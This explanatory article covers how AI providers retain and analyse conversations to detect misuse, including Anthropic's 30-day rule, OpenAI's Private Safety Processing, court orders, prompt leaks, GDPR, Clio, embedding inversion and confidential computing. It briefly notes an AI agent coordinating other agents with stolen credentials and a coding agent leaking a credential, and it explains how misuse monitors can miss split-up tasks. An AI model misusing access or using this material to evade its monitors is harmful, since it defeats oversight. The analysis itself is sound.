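Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, and it later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. Only about three weeks before the September announcement, the company had called retention essential. One explanation is that it considers these customers low-risk. The exemption covers only their own internal business applications, Anthropic can withdraw it, and classifiers still check each request as it arrives. However, attackers could steal an exempt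 customer's credentials. Anthropic says attackers have used credentials stolen from business customers, and that this misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time.

The new system entered public beta on 23 November, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. It works with Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, and Anthropic plans to add Microsoft's platform. The change Willing reported in September mainly affected where customers could store the retained data, although the headline said Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement. In November, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that businesses using the new system must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Businesses that don't use it and have no temporary exemption remain under the June rule.

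Storing the data should cost customers little. Anthropic told Metz that it expected the fees to be "immaterial". A company that sends a million requests a day, each with 40 kilobytes of text, would have about 1.2 terabytes in storage at any time if it kept the data for 30 days. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost about $30 a month. The cloud provider would also charge for reading, writing and transferring the data.

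Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements now look much more alike than they did in August. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said then that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Under its new system, Anthropic also receives an alert without the conversations behind it. Gogia also said that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation instead of removing it, and this now applies to both companies' customers.

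### Why 30 days

Anthropic has argued for storing conversations, but not for storing them for 30 days specifically. In its September announcement, it said only that detection requires data from "a meaningful period of time", and Help Net Security pointed out that the company never explains the number. Thirty days was already the usual limit for API traffic at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic probably applied its usual period to customers who had been exempt, without working out how long detection requires.

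A monitor can detect several kinds of misuse with less than 30 days of records. A program can send hundreds of variations of one prompt within an hour. The fake dating apps and the account networks that copied Claude sent so much traffic that a few days of records would probably be enough to detect them.

Hacking campaigns are a better reason to keep conversations for 30 days. The activist with stolen API keys worked for a month, and the 2025 espionage campaign lasted at least several days. Anthropic has also used a more recent operation to explain why it needs to monitor across requests. That operation targeted about 50 organisations, and an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Neither Anthropic's 2025 report nor Help Net Security's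 article gives the full length of the operation it describes, so neither case shows whether a week of records would have been enough.

Slower projects can last longer than the records. If someone's requests are spread evenly over *L* days and the provider keeps each one for *W* days, the chance that two randomly chosen requests were made close enough together for a monitor to compare them is

1 − (1 − W/L)²,

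provided that *L* is at least as long as *W*. With 30 days of records, the chance is 75% for a project that takes 60 days, 56% for one that takes 90 days and 31% for one that takes 180. A monitor doesn't need every pair, so a project with many requests may still be easy to detect. A project with only four requests could easily escape.

A monitor also might not compare all 30 days of stored conversations. Anthropic's systems analyse a "rolling window" of traffic that could be shorter than the retention period. Help Net Security noted that the company doesn't say how long the window is.

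Retention also affects investigations that begin with an outside tip. If the tip arrives six weeks after the misuse, the provider will usually have deleted unflagged API conversations. Consumer conversations may still be available, because OpenAI keeps saved ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them.

No provider appears to have published detection rates with and without retention. Anthropic gives none in its explanations of the 30-day rule, and neither does OpenAI in its August commitment. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests of Brown and colleagues' pooled monitor and of TwinGate with a smaller store, but neither measured how detection changes with how long a provider keeps conversations.

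Anthropic could measure this by running its monitor on records of campaigns it has already traced, as they would have looked with a limit of one, seven or 30 days, and counting how many the monitor still caught. The test could show whether seven days would work almost as well as 30, in which case customers would have to store less than a quarter as much text. It could not show whether 30 days is long enough, because the sample would leave out campaigns that nobody noticed, including any that were too slow for the current limit.

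## What stored conversations expose

Any conversation that a provider keeps for its monitor can also reach a court, a thief or one of the provider's employees. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that the security company Harmonic Security sampled a million prompts to 300 AI tools in spring 2025 and found sensitive data in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of uploaded files. At the rate for prompts, if a company's staff send 10,000 a day and the provider keeps them for 30 days, about 13,000 sensitive prompts would be in storage at any time.

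### Legal holds and court orders

A legal hold is a duty to keep evidence that may matter in a lawsuit. It overrides a provider's promise to delete conversations, because an agreement with a customer can't cancel a duty to a court. Deletion policies usually allow for this. OpenAI, for example, promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons, according to Tom's Guide.

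In the best-known case, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. Someone who deleted a chat on 1 June would have expected it to be gone by 1 July, but OpenAI still had it in September. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept those it had already saved. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their conversations.

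The parties then argued about how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations first asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that even a chat with no newspaper text can help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. That matters for OpenAI's defense of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

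Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order on how the parties must handle evidence adequately protected them. He noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls are wiretapped. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI*, he added that OpenAI legally owns the logs and that courts don't have to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

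The sample was reportedly 0.5% of the stored logs. If OpenAI drew it at random, someone with 100 conversations in the logs had a 39% chance of having at least one in the sample, and someone with 1,000 had a chance above 99%. Lee also puts the total in the tens of billions, which would make the share smaller than 0.5%. With 20 billion logs, the chances would be about 10% and 63%. Each record is a whole conversation, so it can still contain details the user wrote about, such as an illness or employer, after the user's name is deleted.

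In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of relevant conversations or made them unsearchable, and had concealed its own searches for their articles (CNA, *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI*). *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports a further allegation that, before the Times sued, OpenAI had already collected about 78 million anonymised conversations to assess whether ChatGPT infringed other authors' rights. If so, OpenAI was searching users' chats for a purpose that few of them would have expected.

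OpenAI denies violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). A spokesman called the accusations false and said the newspapers were trying to invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case (The Insider, *СМИ во главе с The New York Times потребовали наказать OpenAI*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

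The newspapers wanted the logs as evidence about copyright, regardless of why OpenAI had kept them. A court could likewise order a provider to produce conversations from an archive kept for safety. If that archive also linked each person's accounts, it would reveal more about that person than a sample of separate chats would.

Police can demand stored conversations too. In the United States, they generally need a search warrant for the content of messages, but a subpoena may be enough for account details such as a name. Some providers publish counts of these demands, but the counts are a poor guide to how many people are affected. If court orders were counted the same way, the order for 20 million conversations would count as one. A stateful defense also creates a list of accounts with suspicion scores, which police could demand, and most of the people on it may be innocent.

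### Nearly two million bait prompts

A prompt can leak before anyone decides how long to keep it. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led a test of this from July to November 2026. His team sent AI services nearly 2 million prompts, each containing a unique piece of bait, such as a secret web link or a key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account that Dragos controlled. Dragos published the results on 19 November, according to *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*.

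According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret appeared in only one request to one provider. Anyone who later used a secret must therefore have obtained it, directly or indirectly, from a company that handled that request. To narrow down the source, Moore also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which copies leaked.

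The researchers found signs that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*). Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the thieves almost certainly copied them too.

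Moore also found leaks at intermediaries. A gateway such as OpenRouter sends each request to a host, and the host or a reseller may pass it on again. Moore's team traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which ran through a system nobody could identify. Some resellers could read and keep prompts with ordinary logging tools. Moore recommends that customers who can't run a model themselves deal directly with a major provider.

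Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory also opened the secret links in more than half of the requests for its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked for zero data retention or no data collection, so the marking evidently gave no protection. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* identifies the laboratory as MiniMax, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Automated programs returned to some links two or three days after the request. Someone in China opened another after 24 days, so at least the link had been kept that long.

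OpenRouter responded by removing three hosts. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, and gives each company's explanation:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential on the code-sharing site GitHub. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker broke into a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and may have had access until 8 November.
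- Novita had set up its routing incorrectly and sent some requests to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* gives the same three names. But according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed companies. The removed companies may also not be the three that Dragos found compromised, since Novita describes a routing mistake rather than a break-in. OpenRouter says nobody breached its own systems. It withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses that receive requests for particular models), some as a precaution, and will test hosts with its own bait.

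Of the three explanations, only Together AI's clearly involves stored prompts. A shorter retention period might have limited that leak, but it would have done little about an attacker on a live server or requests sent to the wrong company. Moore also found that a host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which suggests that the thief copied them as they arrived. Customers' prompts can therefore leak even from a host that keeps its promise to store nothing.

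The method can prove a leak but can't prove that a route is safe, because a thief may copy a prompt and never try the key. It also can't show what share of all AI traffic leaks, because the 2,000 routes are not a representative sample of what customers use. The results are strong evidence that chains of cheap resellers are risky, but much weaker evidence about conversations that customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

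### Leaks of chat logs

Major services have exposed conversations too, although the known cases were not thefts of a central archive. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority cited the breach when it temporarily banned the service.

In 2025 a sharing feature caused a larger exposure. When people created a link to show a chat to a friend, search engines could also find the chat, and conversations with ChatGPT and Grok began to appear in Google results. A researcher whose account appears in the AI Incident Database then retrieved 143,142 shared conversations with several chatbots. Obsidian Security's *143,000 Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT Chats Publicly Accessible. Were You Exposed?* reports that these included chats with Claude and Copilot and were publicly accessible on Archive.org,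 which keeps copies of web pages. OpenAI removed the feature, but a provider can't delete copies that someone else has archived.

Smaller companies have left whole databases open. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes a server at Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps, that exposed 116 gigabytes of logs in 2025. The logs contained users' prompts and the tokens that kept them logged in, which a thief could have used to take over accounts and read full chat histories. The server held only two to seven days of logs at a time, which limited what a thief could take in a single visit. But it may have been visible from mid-February until researchers found it on 22 April, and anyone who copied the logs every few days during that time would have collected more than two months of them.

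Fowler's *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* describes three open databases with about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, an American repair business. The records included chat transcripts, audio recordings, names, addresses and telephone numbers. A business that builds a chatbot on a provider's model often keeps its own copy of the conversations, and the provider's retention limits don't apply to that copy.

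The information that links accounts can leak even when the conversations do not. In November 2025 an attacker took details about some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed visits to OpenAI's developer website. OpenAI says the attacker obtained no chats, API requests or identity documents. Stateful defenses need more identifying data than stateless ones, and any contractor that receives this data can leak it.

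### Staff access and false suspicion

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all allow staff or contractors to read some consumer conversations to improve their models, fix faults or investigate misuse. Users who opt out of having their conversations used to improve models can still have them read in misuse investigations. Microsoft says nobody can opt out of human review completely, because it needs some review to investigate suspected violations. Anthropic separates conversations from account details before staff read them for training, but this protects privacy much less in a misuse investigation, which aims to identify who is responsible.

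A stateful defense gives human reviewers access to more of what users write. A reviewer may need to read only one request to check a flag on it, but has to read several conversations to check a pattern, some about unrelated matters. If the monitor pools requests from many accounts, the reviewer may also read messages from unrelated people whom the system grouped together by mistake.

Most of the people whose chats reviewers read may be innocent. In the first section's example, about 4% of flags were correct. At that precision, a team that reviewed 1,920 flags a day would read the conversations of more than 1,800 innocent people every day. Better monitors would reduce that number, and restricting access to a few approved staff would limit who sees the conversations, but someone would still have to read a flagged person's conversations to clear them.

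Wrongly flagged users often can't respond, because they usually learn of the flag only if the provider refuses a request or closes their account. They can then appeal, though some ChatGPT users have complained that OpenAI rejected their appeals within minutes. In the European Union, they can also ask the provider for a copy of their personal data and object to how it uses that data. Users there can generally ask for a person to reconsider a fully automated decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Losing a chatbot account might count as serious for a freelancer whose work depends on it, but probably not for someone who uses it for recipes. The provider may have good reason to withhold the details of a flag, since an attacker could use them to learn what the monitor looks for.

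### Whether monitoring changes what people ask

People who expect someone to read their conversations may stop asking about illness, sex, crime or politics, even when their questions are legal. Some evidence for this comes from Wikipedia, where views of articles on subjects related to terrorism fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Many of the readers who stayed away must have had innocent reasons for their interest.

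This is a weak basis for predicting what chatbot users will do. Snowden's revelations concerned secret government surveillance and received enormous publicity, whereas a retention policy is a few paragraphs that most users never read. But people tell chatbots far more about themselves than they reveal by opening an encyclopedia article, so they have more reason to hold back.

A provider could measure the effect directly by telling a random half of new users, in plain words, that it compares their conversations to look for misuse, and then counting how many in each half ask about health or law. No provider appears to have published such an experiment. A survey would be a poor substitute, because people who say they worry about privacy often keep using the service as before. Until someone runs the experiment, any estimate of the effect, whether zero or large, is a guess.

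### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows stateful defenses, but a provider must justify what data it collects and how long it keeps them. Under the principle of data minimisation, a provider may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires. An embedding that the provider can link to an account is normally personal data too, so storing embeddings instead of text does not exempt a system from the regulation.

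The provider also needs a legal basis. Consent would work badly, since an attacker could simply refuse it. The most likely basis for safety monitoring is legitimate interests, which requires the provider to show that:

1. it has a real and lawful interest;
2. the processing is necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work about as well;
3. the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

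Preventing serious misuse should easily meet the first condition. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EU's data protection regulators cited fraud detection and better detection of security threats as examples of interests that may be legitimate. The opinion does not cover how long a chatbot service may keep conversations for safety monitoring.

Necessity is harder to show. A regulator could ask why a provider keeps conversations for 30 days and not seven, and Anthropic has not publicly explained why it chose 30. A provider that relies on legitimate interests under the GDPR has to answer this kind of question. The American court did not have to ask it about the ChatGPT logs, because Stein held that the court need not choose the least burdensome method.

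Data minimisation also conflicts with detecting misuse that is split across requests. A provider could collect less by storing only suspicious requests, as the buffer of 30 requests per user roughly does. But the parts of a split-up task may all look harmless, so the provider can't know in advance which ones it will need. It could argue that it therefore has to store everything. Because the same argument would justify almost any archive, a regulator would probably want evidence that storing harmless-looking requests improves detection.

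The GDPR gives stronger protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A provider relying on legitimate interests to process such data must also meet one of the further conditions the regulation lists, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. This is awkward for a general chatbot, because anyone may mention an illness in any conversation. The GDPR's restrictions on data about criminal offences may also cover a record that someone is probably planning a crime.

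Because of professional confidentiality rules, a lawyer who puts a client's documents into a chatbot has to consider whether the provider's staff could read them. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It can therefore strongly protect symptoms sent by a hospital's system, but it generally doesn't apply when a patient types the same symptoms into a consumer chatbot, which leaves them with very little legal protection.

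A provider usually processes a business customer's data on that customer's instructions. If it also searches the data for misuse for its own reasons, it probably takes on legal responsibility for that search, and the customer needs a lawful basis for allowing it. This is one reason a bank can agree that monitoring is sensible but still be unable to accept it without new contracts.

### Weighing privacy against undetected misuse

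Undetected misuse also harms people, and much of that harm is to their privacy. The Iranian developer and the consultant for Mali's intelligence service, both in Anthropic's September report, used Claude to build tools for spying on people. The people under surveillance had no say in how long Anthropic kept its customers' conversations. In a more everyday example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters and Axios quotes, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. If nobody connects these questions, the company's employees and customers may lose far more personal data than the monitor would have read.

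A proportionality test must compare the harm that monitoring prevents with the harm it causes, so only the additional misuse that stored conversations help to stop should count as a benefit of storing them. In Brown and colleagues' harder test, pooling requests raised recall by about 11 percentage points at the same false positive rate. At that rate, a service with 100 campaigns a year would catch about 11 more. Some of those attackers could have done the same work with a model on their own computer, and the provider would catch others only after the damage was done. Storing the conversations would therefore prevent only the harm that the remaining few would have caused.

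The privacy risk falls on everyone whose conversations the provider stores. Most of them will never notice any harm, but a single breach or court order can affect millions. Multiplying the small chance of a leak by the number of users gives a rough estimate of expected harm, which is still useful for comparing retention periods. If seven days of records would catch nine of the 11 extra campaigns and 30 days would catch all 11, the longer period would catch two more campaigns but more than quadruple the amount of stored text.

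Catching two more campaigns could easily justify the longer retention period if they were attempts to make a biological weapon, but not if they were fake job applications, which cause real but limited losses. This favours long retention only for the models and subjects where one missed campaign could be catastrophic, and much shorter periods elsewhere. Anthropic's rule partly follows this logic because it applies only to the company's most capable models, but it doesn't distinguish between subjects, so it covers a question about a sick child as fully as one about a virus.

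## Analysing conversations without showing them to staff

Providers can limit the harm that stored conversations can do by deleting them sooner, or by having software compare them and show staff only its conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built such software, and researchers have developed several techniques that could protect privacy further. All of these methods make it harder to check whether the software was right.

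### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September 2026, a month after previewing it, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

The system has two versions. With zero data retention, the customer holds the stored content. With Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI holds encrypted logs for customers it has excluded from zero data retention.

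In both versions, software reads related interactions together and looks for signs of misuse. If it finds any, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected misuse, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the conversation even when the software has flagged it.

A signal this narrow reveals very little. If there were 20 categories and five levels of severity, there would be only 100 possible alerts, each containing no more information than a two-digit number. That protects the customer's secrets well, although an alert for severe misuse at a named hospital would be sensitive by itself. But the signal also gives OpenAI's staff almost no help in judging whether the software made a mistake.

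With zero data retention, the customer's storage holds most of the record of earlier interactions, for 30 days according to Convective. According to OpenAI's newsletter, the company's software discards the data after each analysis and keeps only the signals. The August announcement sets no time limit on keeping them.

The announcement also doesn't explain how the software decides that two interactions are related. It lists coordination across accounts as a risk, but if each customer's content is stored separately under separate keys, the software can compare two customers' conversations only if it has permission to read both stores at once. Without that permission, OpenAI could still notice that ten customers had set off the same type of alert in one week, but it could not tell whether their conversations were parts of the same task.

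### When the customer has the evidence

A customer can investigate an alert using the information in its own systems. It can also choose to send relevant material to OpenAI to appeal, explain legitimate work or help with an investigation.

This should work well for a bank with one dishonest employee. The bank wants to find the employee, already has the right to examine work accounts, and knows whether a suspicious project was an authorised security test. Its staff are probably better judges than OpenAI's would be.

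It works much less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A reseller that knowingly serves banned users would receive the full alert about its own traffic, and OpenAI only the category and severity. The reseller would have no reason to share the conversations and would have an obvious motive to tamper with the storage. OpenAI could still close the account, but only based on a signal it couldn't check.

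An innocent person who uses a company's app has no direct way to show OpenAI the conversation that led to a block. The company has to investigate and appeal on that person's behalf, and a small developer may not bother for one user.

In the Private Retention version, people may review the logs if the law requires it, which complicates the promise about access. OpenAI says in the August announcement that its staff have no copies of the keys to content it stores for customers. But the legal exception only matters if the customer or OpenAI can decrypt the logs. A business that wants protection from court orders would need to know which of them can.

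### What outsiders can check

In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how the system would work or handle false positives. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers customers to a white paper's appendix. Neither the announcement nor the documentation's description of the system gives its recall or false positive rate.

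Customers can see what the system writes to their storage, and many cloud platforms record each use of a customer's encryption key. But customers can't tell from this whether OpenAI's software discards its working copy afterwards or sends OpenAI anything besides the category and severity. Sanchit Vir Gogia, the analyst CBINEWS interviewed, considers the design entirely feasible and says the difficulty is verifying it. He also says it isn't a forensic record, meaning one that an investigator could use to reconstruct what happened.

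Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leave the evidence with the customer in much the same way. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) describes both companies as moving from a promise not to look at customers' data to an architecture that prevents them from looking. That overstates the change, because outsiders can't yet inspect the systems' central software. The customer's control over storage does technically limit the provider, but what happens to the text while the provider's software is reading it still depends partly on a promise.

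### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic had been working on a related problem since 2024. It wanted to know how people used Claude without having staff read their conversations, and its researchers built a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described that December in *Clio*. It works in stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of, for example, what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
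2. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.

Analysts then browse the descriptions, which the system arranges from broad subjects to narrow ones. They might see that many people ask for help choosing batteries, but not who asked or what any one person wrote.

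To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio's clusters identified the right topic for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers also had a model rate how much private information remained after each stage and found almost none in the final descriptions.

The 94% score is good evidence that the descriptions represent common uses fairly, but it doesn't measure recall for misuse. On a service where misuse is rare, a system that sorted every ordinary conversation correctly and missed every harmful one could get almost the same score.

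### What Clio finds and what it loses

In September 2024 Anthropic used Clio to identify a coordinated network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engine results. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts, so their conversations formed a visible cluster. Anthropic removed the accounts. It also used Clio to find people reselling access to Claude without permission.

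To remove accounts, somebody on the safety team must be able to trace a cluster back to the accounts in it, so the privacy of the summaries depends on who has that ability. Clio reduces how much staff read, but it still requires collecting the original conversations and keeping them at least until they are summarised.

Clio is much less suited to detecting a task that one person has split into separate questions. It would group the robot builder's battery question with thousands of others about batteries and the motor question with others about motors, with nothing to connect the two. If the questions were unusual enough to form their own cluster, Clio would drop it for being too small. This minimum size protects the privacy of someone with a rare illness, but it would also hide someone asking about a rare weapon.

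Clio was more useful for finding errors in other monitors. Anthropic compared Clio's clusters with the conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged. This showed that the classifiers sometimes missed harmful material in translation requests and wrongly flagged some harmless subjects, such as fights with monsters in role-playing games. A reviewer who checks flagged conversations one at a time would see the false flags but not the missed material.

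Clio suits periodic review better than live blocking because it reaches most of its conclusions only after processing a large batch of conversations. A cluster can't meet the minimum size when its first conversation arrives, and its description applies to the whole group rather than to the next request. The live monitors in the earlier experiments decide on each request as it arrives. Anthropic could use what it learns from Clio to build a classifier for live traffic, but the first group of offenders would already have received their answers. When the paper came out, Anthropic said it did not use Clio's results to take automatic action against users.

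A later Anthropic system, described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), keeps more of the detail an investigator needs. One model summarises each interaction, and another reads the summaries together to look for harm. Anthropic designed the system for a version of Claude that operates a computer, where one click on an advertisement is harmless but thousands may amount to fraud. Reviewers can read an overview and then examine the interactions behind it, so a group doesn't have to be large for them to notice it.

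In a 2025 report on misuse, Anthropic credited both methods, together with classifiers, but didn't separate their contributions. The cases included a commercial propaganda operation that ran more than 100 fake social media personas. A summary can also omit the one detail that matters, such as an unusual material in a long list, and the model that reads the summaries cannot detect the omission.

### Recovering text from embeddings

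Conversations may not stay private even if a provider deletes the text and stores only embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent it. Researchers have become much better at turning embeddings back into text. This matters for TwinGate and several of the image defenses, which work with little besides embeddings.

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding, though not their order. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues used a program that guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding, and repeatedly corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts (about 24 words) word for word, and 89% of patients' full names in clinical notes.

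Longer texts were much harder to recover. At 128 tokens and with a different encoder, the program recovered only about 8% exactly, although many of its other reconstructions were close enough to reveal what the text was about.

Embedding a short text offers little protection because the embedding has room for the whole text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains at most about 16 bits of information, so 32 tokens contain at most about 500. An embedding of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold more than 12,000. A text of 1,000 tokens would fill or exceed that space. Encoders don't use the space this efficiently, but the battery question would still fit many times over.

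Those attacks needed access to the encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) describes a method that doesn't. It learns to translate embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one. For some pairs of encoders, this made it possible to extract information from as many as 80% of the emails in a test set. Someone who steals only the database may therefore still learn a lot from it.

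A provider can add random noise to the embeddings, which makes the exact wording harder to recover. Searches still work with a small amount of noise, since they only need related texts to remain closer together than unrelated ones. But noise offers limited privacy, because monitoring only works if the embedding still reveals what a request is for, and the purpose is often the most private part. For example, an embedding could reveal that an account asked about leaving a violent partner, even if the exact words can't be recovered.

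Someone with the encoder and the database can also check a guess about what a user asked without reconstructing the text. They can embed a question, such as whether a particular drug is safe in pregnancy, and look for close matches. TwinGate runs the same search on every request. Storing embeddings instead of text saves space and makes casual reading harder, but it doesn't make the record anonymous.

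### Differential privacy and rare individuals

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output of a calculation. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised calculation *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S].

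A small ε means strong protection, because the output is almost equally likely with or without that person. Practical systems often add a tiny allowance for failure to the right-hand side, but the examples here omit that allowance.

A provider can add random noise to a count before publishing it, such as the number of accounts that asked about batteries. At ε = 1, the noise typically changes the count by about one account. A reader can still tell 5,000 accounts from 4,000, but can't tell whether a particular person was counted.

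The definition creates a serious problem for a monitor that flags individuals. Let *D* contain an attacker's requests, let *D′* contain a harmless user's requests in their place, and let *S* be the outputs in which the monitor flags that account. The definition then requires that

recall ≤ e^ε × false positive rate.

With a false positive rate of 0.2%, the monitor can catch at most the following share of attackers:

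| ε | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 81% |

A recall of 80% therefore requires an ε of about 6. At that setting, one person's data can make an output 400 times more likely, so people get very little privacy. A better algorithm cannot avoid this, because differential privacy protects everyone whose data is unusual, including attackers.

The differential privacy guarantee weakens as more accounts change together. For ten coordinated accounts, the factor at ε = 1 becomes e^10, or about 22,000, and the bound no longer prevents detection. A differentially private system could therefore reveal an operation with thousands of accounts while hiding each honest user.

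*Urania* describes such a system, which researchers at Google built in 2025. It follows the same general plan as Clio but adds noise when it forms clusters and chooses the keywords that describe them. Clio's minimum cluster size gives no comparable guarantee. If the minimum were 50 accounts, someone who controlled 49 could fill them with conversations like a target's and see whether the cluster appeared. If it did, at least one other account had held a similar conversation. Urania limits what anyone can learn this way, but its descriptions are less detailed.

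For a stateful defense, differential privacy is most useful for reporting. A provider could publish noisy counts of flags, appeals and reversed bans, which would help outsiders estimate the defense's precision without exposing any user.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing means processing data in hardware designed to stop the machine's operator from reading it. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. Before a customer sends any data, a procedure called remote attestation shows which software is running in that area. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the fingerprint matches a version the customer has approved, the customer's computer sends the data.

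OpenAI is testing this under the name Private Inference. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Prompts and answers are supposed to stay encrypted outside the protected hardware, so that OpenAI's own engineers can't read them while the model is running. OpenAI has given no date for general release. Apple uses a similar approach for Siri requests processed in the cloud, and publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

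Private Inference protects the model's work, while Private Safety Processing checks for misuse, and the two could support each other. If the safety software also ran in attested hardware, a customer could confirm which program was reading its conversations and what that program could send out. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this kind of infrastructure, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and can give stronger assurances than a policy alone. The talk also covers difficulties such as appeals, incidents and software updates.

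Any change to the software changes its fingerprint, so somebody would have to examine each new version. A provider may want to adjust its monitor every week as attackers change their habits. Attestation proves only that a particular program is running, so the chip will also sign the fingerprint of a program with a fault that leaks data.

Publishing the whole monitor would also help attackers study it. To avoid this, a provider could separate the program that judges conversations from a small program that controls what leaves the protected area. Outsiders could inspect the small program and confirm that it releases only a category and a severity, while the rules for detecting misuse stayed secret. This would show them that the monitor couldn't leak much, but they still couldn't check how well it detected misuse.

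Over the past decade, researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from the hardware's protected areas, for example by timing operations or observing which parts of memory a program uses. In October 2025, American researchers showed that someone with physical access to current Intel and AMD servers could obtain signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. An operator with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

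Manufacturers of confidential computing hardware generally exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers, but here the operator is one of the parties the customer wants to keep out. The technology would still stop a curious employee and make secret access riskier and more expensive. It gives much less assurance against a provider that is prepared to tamper with its own machines, or a government with the power to make it do so.

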